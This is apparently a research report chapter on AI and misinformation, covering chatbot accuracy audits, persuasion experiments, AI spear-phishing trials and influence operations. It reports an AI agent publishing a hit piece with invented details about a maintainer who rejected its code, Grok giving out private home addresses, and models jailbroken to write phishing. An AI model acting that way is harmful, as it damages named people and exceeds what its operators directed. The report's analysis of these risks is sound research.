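Answers that repeat a falsehood and then hedge are the hardest to score. For example, Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution. NPR asked whether each answer began correctly, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It counted three yeses as a debunk, three noes as a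 complete failure and anything else as "muddled". The middle category is worth keeping because a reader who stops after the first paragraph of a muddled answer may believe the falsehood.

Refusals also need their own category. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the shares of false answers and non-responses, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those two.

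| Ten chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 18% | 35% |
| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Correct debunk | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The share of questions that got false answers almost doubled from 2024 to 2025, but correct answers also became more common. The chatbots declined nearly a third of the questions in 2024 and answered all of them in 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) and NewsGuard both connect this change with the arrival of web search. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. This comparison is also imperfect, because the questions they declined in 2024 may have been the hard ones.

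Whether the change did harm depends on what the user would have done after a refusal. A false answer is worse than a refusal for someone who would have looked elsewhere, but users who would have given up now have a better chance of learning the truth.

### What the main audits found

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots and reported a rate of false answers of just over 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but it offers the results only to readers who fill in a form. Its July audit found rates of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. These are not directly comparable with the January rate because the July audit covered only pro-China claims and left out hostile requests.

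The EBU and BBC judged more than 3,000 answers, of which 2,709 were replies to the 30 shared questions. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these replies. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results debunked them less often, but still did so in most cases overall. Google's summaries did best, and Bing's failed more than half the time.

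The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims online, before and after publishing its own fact checks. According to the newsletter Indicator, Full Fact logged 39 major errors over five months, and some answers improved once the chatbot could cite the fact check. Most auditors test a claim only once, so they cannot detect this kind of improvement.

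| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, each asked in 3 ways, one of them hostile | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 30 questions from audiences | Free versions of 4 assistants | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked in 2 ways | 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
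| Full Fact, published August 2026 | Fake content and false claims online, tracked over 5 months | Several models | A major error | 39 errors |

### Why the results differ

The EBU and NewsGuard percentages measure different things. An answer with a broken link and no factual mistake could count towards the EBU's 45% but would pass NewsGuard's test. The EBU's 20% for accuracy is closer to what NewsGuard measures, although most of the EBU's audience questions were not built around a falsehood. Adding criteria can raise the total. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

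One product can also skew an average. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers in the EBU study, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

The wording of the EBU's questions may have contributed. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. An assistant that finds nothing suitable may be more likely to credit the broadcaster with something it never reported.

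Different audits can show opposite trends. Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, but the false-answer rate measured by NewsGuard rose over roughly the same period. Chatbots could have become better at summarising the news while also answering more questions about hoaxes that they would once have declined.

NPR's comparison with search engines depends on how it scored them. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, even if few readers would click on it. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the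 "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions matters if the aim is to estimate how often an ordinary search goes wrong, but people who have just seen a hoax on social media do ask such questions.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in the results of its chatbot audits. It sells reliability labels for news sources, and in June 2026 it launched its own chatbot, which costs $6 a month after a free period. In the launch announcement, NewsGuard told customers that leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time (NewsGuard, 2026), although its January audit had put the rate at just over 28%. This interest does not make the audits wrong, and NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules and shares test questions with researchers who ask. But it chooses the claims from its own catalogue, and choosing harder ones would raise the failure rate without breaking those rules.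 The NPR test is a partial check, since NPR scored the answers itself but relied on NewsGuard's claims and fact checks.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, because they are losing readers to AI summaries and want regulators to act. Their journalists were judging how assistants had used their employers' work. An organisation choosing a chatbot should therefore test the options with its own questions and treat the published rates as a guide to what can go wrong.

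### How much thirty questions can show

Suppose a chatbot fails 9 of 30 questions. The observed rate p is 30%, but another 30 questions of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the chatbot fails 9 of 30 questions, the interval is 17% to 48%, so the result fits both a fairly good chatbot and one that fails almost half the time.

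This assumes that the questions are independent, which three questions about one hoax are not. A chatbot that finds only false pages for the first question will probably find the same pages for the others. The auditor therefore divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per claim and ρ is the correlation between their results. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the questions about a claim pass or fail together.

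| 30 questions on 10 claims, 9 failures | Effective number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 30 | 17% to 48% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 15 | 13% to 55% |
| ρ = 1 | 10 | 11% to 60% |

Testing more chatbots does not make up for testing few claims. The 11 chatbots that NewsGuard tests answer 330 questions in each round, but the questions cover only ten claims, and one unusually obscure hoax can affect every chatbot at once. This may explain why the failure rate fell from 40% to 25% between June and July 2025. Because the rate can change that much in a month, comparing two Augusts gives only weak evidence of a trend.

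Rankings of individual products are even less reliable. Lin and Blachez report that Meta AI was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a false claim in Mandarin as in English. It was asked 20 questions in each language and gave five false answers in Mandarin (25%) and two in English (10%). The intervals are 11% to 47% and 3% to 30%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Small audits can detect very large changes. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later, according to The Decoder. Chance is unlikely to produce that difference, even with only ten claims in each round. Detecting a more typical change, such as a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20%, takes about 290 independent questions in each round for an 80% probability of success. An auditor who puts the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day usually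 needs fewer, because the claims are equally hard in both tests.

With 90 failures in 300 independent questions, the interval narrows to between 25% and 35%. An organisation that can score 300 answers will learn more about the overall rate by asking about 300 claims once each than about 30 claims ten times each. Repeating a question is worthwhile when the organisation needs to know how often one dangerous falsehood, such as a wrong drug dose, recurs.

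## Measuring whether AI-written propaganda changes minds

A chatbot may write a falsehood for a propagandist, but people still have to read it, believe it and act on it. Public discussion often treats evidence of one step as evidence of them all.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | The texts themselves, or a test of how often a model agrees to write them | Whether anyone saw them |
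| Reaching people | A count of real people who saw or answered the texts, leaving out the operation's own accounts | Whether those people agreed |
| Changing beliefs | A randomised experiment that measures opinions before and after | Whether people acted on the change |
| Changing behaviour | A randomised experiment that records actions, such as signatures or donations | How many people would take part outside the experiment |

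For *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) sent hostile prompts to eight models and counted how often each produced misinformation that broke the rules. The rates ranged from 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 80% for an open model whose safety training someone had removed. A propagandist can clearly complete the first step, obtaining the text, but these rates don't measure whether it would convince a reader.

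### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which might chat about a non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation rather than from differences in who chose to talk with a chatbot.

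Suppose both groups start at 45, the group shown the propaganda ends at 56 and the control group ends at 47. The effect is nine points, not eleven, because the control group rose two points without seeing the propaganda.

A nine-point effect is a shift along an agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. Some studies instead report the share of people who support a policy, and the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

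A follow-up weeks later shows how much of the change lasted. Researchers also need to check who dropped out. If people annoyed by the chatbot leave early, the results from those who remain will overstate how persuasive it was.

### The two large studies of 2025

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about three points less than a conversation with it. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Drop-out was between 1.7% and 3.5%, according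 to the study's preprint.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates, rather than policies, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Science in Poland reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him.

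The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters. One possible reason is that Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the effect persisted after a month. They compare the effect with that of political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison favours the chatbots, because viewers can ignore an advert, whereas Lin's participants had agreed to a conversation and knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

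### Persuasion and inaccuracy

Both studies found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims, and that some of these claims are wrong. In the *Science* study, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

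Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive. The test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Errors look like a side effect of making many claims quickly. People running a campaign can therefore misinform others unintentionally, and a developer who removes the errors may not make the chatbot any less persuasive.

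### Newer models against adverts and human experts

Earlier studies found language models roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled these studies and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also found chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as campaign videos.

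Models released later in 2025 were more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, tested seven models on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees. Four of the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

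Language models have now also changed opinions more than human experts did, in a series of experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

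Speed explains much of the gap. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The platform also stopped people from pasting text, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

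The participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation can therefore still have a small effect months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or only restore what had faded.

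Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and the two were equally persuasive. Distrust of a particular model may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people thought it was biased.

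### Opinions and actions

A campaign usually wants people to act, and a change of opinion is a poor predictor of action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

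The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the approaches. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second. Even with 15 conditions, a true correlation as high as 0.5 would fit the data.

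The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Measuring only opinions will therefore miss a campaign that gets existing supporters to act.

Like signing a petition, the other action these researchers have tested required little of participants. In the experiments with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 15p more than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

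### Whether a profile makes the argument stronger

If a model can infer someone's age, job and worries from their posts, it could presumably write an argument to suit them. The *Science* study tested this in three ways. The researchers put participants' opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with nine demographic and political facts, and used the same information to choose between possible replies. The table compares the average gain from this tailoring with the gains from other changes.

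| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
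| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 | 8.6 |

To select replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, however, selecting replies this way increased persuasion only slightly more than personalisation did. So the claim that training matters far more than profiling holds for open models and for whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o, but not for every kind of training.

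Studies of personalisation disagree partly because the effect is small. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Most studies are far smaller, so they will usually miss the effect, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, for example, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

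A profile has less to add to a conversation than to an advert, because people tell the chatbot what they think and it can respond to that without a profile. Personalisation also assumes that people respond differently to the same argument, since tailoring would gain little if one argument worked best on nearly everyone. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes this assumption as disputed.

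The *Science* study used participants' survey answers, which are less detailed than the profiles AutoProfiler builds from people's posts. A model that knew about someone's debts or illness might gain more than 0.43 points. The result also concerns political opinions and does not apply to fraud, where a personal detail helps a message look genuine.

The advantage of arguing with facts is less certain than the table suggests. Chen, Kalla and Le tested the same instruction on newer models and found that it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When GPT-5 could choose its own approach, it more often urged people to take a concrete step, and conversations with such appeals were the most persuasive. The researchers did not assign these appeals at random, so the appeals may not have caused the difference. A chatbot might make them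 mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

A profile may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to write. In the petition experiments, existing supporters accounted for most of the extra signatures. A campaign that could identify these supporters from their posts would waste fewer conversations. An experiment that assigns people at random cannot detect this advantage.

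### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Every figure so far describes people who took part in a conversation. The effect on a population also depends on how many do:

population shift = share who converse × average shift among them × share of the shift that lasts

Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured the first term with an advert on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages. In the table, a conversation is assumed to move people by ten points, with 40% of that shift lasting a month.

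| Share who converse | Shift at once (points) | Shift after a month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88%, as with the Meta advert | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 13%, the highest estimate for UK voters who used a chatbot to research their choice in 2024 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 100%, as in an experiment | 10 | 4 |

The researchers worked out a similar example in votes. If the advert reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If the lasting effect were five percentage points, those conversations would win about 57,000 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would win about 114,000, but getting 10% of those adults to talk to the original chatbot would win 650,000. An outsider who has to recruit an audience is therefore limited mainly by how many people take part.

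A company that already has the audience does not face this limit. The middle row shows what could happen if the chatbots that voters consult all favoured one side, though a subtle slant would probably move people less than open persuasion.

Cost estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how well persuasion works outside experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost per vote at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect in real life, but that an advert would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. With the median expert's figure of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

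### What influence operations have achieved

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. An AI company can see what an operation asks its models to write but usually not who reads the result, while a social media platform can count the readers but not see the prompts. Reports from either therefore give only part of the evidence.

OpenAI's first detailed report on propaganda made with its models, in May 2024, covered five operations that had used them to write comments and articles, translate text and invent biographies for fake accounts. OpenAI attributed two to Russia and one each to China, Iran and an Israeli company. Several belonged to networks that other investigators had already exposed. OpenAI rated their impact on a six-point scale, from activity confined to one platform to real-world consequences. None scored above two, meaning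 they posted in several places but did not spread to real communities.

Anthropic described a more automated operation in April 2025. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients, and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with work for states but did not confirm who was responsible. The interactions are evidence of reach, but neither company measured whether anyone changed their mind.

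The NATO centre's report makes a much stronger claim. It describes a seven-day campaign against heart medication in which a system of AI agents chose an online forum for people with health anxiety and posted there as five characters, including a doctor, a worried patient and a sceptic whose doubts the others answered. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, by the seventh day the campaign had reached more than 85,000 people, 347 real users had repeated its claims, and searches for "natural heart supplements" had risen by 35% in the target groups.

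The 347 users are about 0.4% of those reached. The account of the campaign leaves out who ran it, how they told real users from fake ones, and whether searches rose among people who had not seen the posts. It presents the campaign as an illustration of how such a system works but reports the results as achievements. Without that information, the figures are better read as a scenario than as a measurement.

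### The dispute over coordinated AI personas

A fake crowd could influence people in a way these persuasion experiments do not test. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn of large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, coordinate with one another and adjust to what works. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a few hundred accounts that appear independent could make a fringe opinion look common even if their arguments persuaded no one.

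Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They said there was already more false content than people cared to read, so producing more of it, or making it more convincing, would change little. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, although their own models beat champion debaters. They point out that pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those people, and that people's attention is still limited.

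The two sides disagree mainly about whether fake accounts can overcome this shortage of attention. A chatbot in an advert needs people to start a conversation, and fewer than 1% did. A fake account can join a forum where people are already talking. But most people there will only glance at its comments, and even a 200-word message that participants had to read changed opinions less than a conversation did. The low impact of known operations in 2024 and 2025 supports the sceptics so far. However, it is weaker evidence about newer agents that need less human help, and it leaves out operations that investigators never found.

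Researchers could test the warning directly by inviting volunteers to a simulated social media site, as Yu and colleagues did in their profiling study, and randomly varying how many of the artificial users share an opinion and whether those users coordinate. They would need to measure what participants believe and what they think others believe, then ask again weeks later. If posts from coordinated users changed opinions no more than the same number of posts from unconnected users, the danger would come from the volume of content rather than the coordination.

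## Phishing and harassment built on personal profiles

Personal details can make a fraudulent message look genuine, though they add little to a political argument. A clerk who receives an email naming her manager and the supplier she pays every month has little reason to ask who really sent it. True details can also make a false accusation more believable, as they did in the murder story about Holmen.

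Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. It used to be rare because someone had to research each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

### The 2024 phishing experiment

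Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a language model could carry out spear phishing. They recruited 101 people around universities, who gave their affiliation and field of study and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking, because a warning would have made participants suspicious. An ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand, and the researchers fully explained the study to participants afterwards.

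For two of the four groups, an AI agent searched the web and wrote a profile of each person. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled someone else.

| Group (about 25 people each) | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An adapted spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
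| Human experts | One email offering research work, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the profile | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the text | 56% |

The experts wrote one email meant to appeal to most students and researchers, so the study does not show that AI had caught up with humans who write to each target individually. The groups were also small, so a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 71%. The gap between the AI emails and the control is too large to be chance, though some of it may come from a more attractive offer. In the follow-up survey, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups gave the personal details as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

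The saving in labour was clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write an email by hand, while their tool did both for about four cents. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trial and click rates, so it is not evidence about newer models despite its date.

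### Later trials

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Software searched the web for each email address, and open models running on the researchers' own machines turned the results into a profile and an email. About 10% of the people who were sent these emails clicked. The rate was 3.7% for generic emails written by a model and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person.

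A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked, a much higher rate than for the models' emails.

Czybik and colleagues say AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from one of the institutes involved, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because the personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The trial also sent generic emails to a few hundred people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

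| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Across the first three rows, the average click rate is about 10% for personalised emails and 6% for generic ones, so personalisation less than doubled it. Each generic figure in those rows is based on only about 100 people. BIFOLD argues that the real danger is greater than the trial suggests, because the models were simple and the university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise. But the university also let all the emails through its spam filter, whereas a criminal's emails might be blocked.

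Personalisation barely helped against the people with the most public information. Given a long profile, the models tended to rephrase the facts or drift away from them. Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations publish less information that outsiders can link to an email address. But shortening a long staff page may not protect staff, since the models in their study did best with short profiles.

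Wrong details can give an attacker away. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 US workers judge AI-written phishing emails based on details they had supplied about their own jobs. Participants chose to open the link 31.9% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when the email also used their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. They knew every email was simulated phishing, so these figures do not estimate how often they would click at work. In a third of their comments about personal details, participants said the details had made a message less convincing. One participant, who never writes lesson plans, was put off by a request for them.

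People were also less likely to report detailed emails. Among responses that rejected the link, the share choosing to report fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and more people chose simply to delete the email. Security teams rely on these reports, so they may learn about a well-tailored attack later than about a crude one.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to send 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a study about email. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked. The emails did not draw on personal profiles, and the trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows only that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people. Reuters (2025) also mentions a 5.8% success rate for the simulated phishing that clients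 of the security firm Proofpoint send to their staff. That rate is per email. The older volunteers received up to three emails each, and their per-email rate was 4.5%.

Evidence from real fraud is more limited. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions. Their accounts show that criminals use ChatGPT, but not how much more they steal with it.

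Since 2024, evidence has grown that AI makes spear phishing cheap, but the evidence that it matches a skilled human has weakened. The human advantage may not last, because these trials used open models or commercial systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since beaten expert humans at political persuasion.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners.

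Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to an article it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. It had searched his past contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent's article was about 1,100 words long and mixed his real record with invented details. The agent later posted an apology but left the article online.

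Some readers believed the agent's article. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its article and not to his own account. This is his impression, not a systematic count. He gives the plausible explanation that checking every claim takes far more work than most readers will do.

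Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity from its public record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour run. Few people could keep that schedule, so the record is good evidence that software was operating the account. It cannot show whose idea the attack was, because a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point.

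The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator calls the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software and describes giving the agent very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words. The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing the article before publication. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the context suggests that "not" is missing. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally but kept it running.

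The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Even if the file is genuine, a human may not have written its most combative parts.

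Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. In the first case, the agent published an attack on a named person that no human had checked. The operator's messages and the model companies' logs could show which is true, but nobody has published them. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

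### The invented quotations

On February 13 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It quoted Shambaugh as warning that inaccurate content can become part of a persistent public record, but he had never said or written this. His blog blocks AI software, and he suspects that an AI tool made up the quotations when it could not open the page.

Two days later Ars Technica retracted the article. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". Futurism later reported that the site had dismissed the senior AI reporter who worked on the article.

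The quotations were believable because Shambaugh had made similar points on his blog. They did not insult him, so readers had even less reason to doubt them than the agent's accusations. He noticed the error because he was following coverage of his own case, but someone quoted in passing might never see the article.

### Chatbots that give out home addresses

A stalker may want a person's address more than any inferred trait. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025), Dupré described asking Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave ten correct current home addresses, seven former ones and four work addresses. It often added phone numbers and relatives' names without being asked, and it refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

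In a dozen cases, Grok gave details of other people, often ones with similar names. A wrong address is dangerous too, because it could send a stalker to a stranger's home. Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that the chatbot would also help plan how to follow and approach a person.

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) points out that Grok's answers credited some of these addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, so Grok did not need to infer them. Anyone could already have bought the same records, but Grok searched crowded databases and combined the results at no charge. Sherman also asked four other chatbots for "someone's" home address, and all of them refused. This was an easier test than Dupré's because he did not name anyone. When he asked where else to look, Gemini named several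 data brokers and ChatGPT described the kinds of services that sell addresses, so a determined stalker may need only one more question after a refusal to learn where to look.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Evidence | Intent | Traceability | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing trials | Logged clicks from known recipients | Researchers imitating criminals | Complete | None reported |
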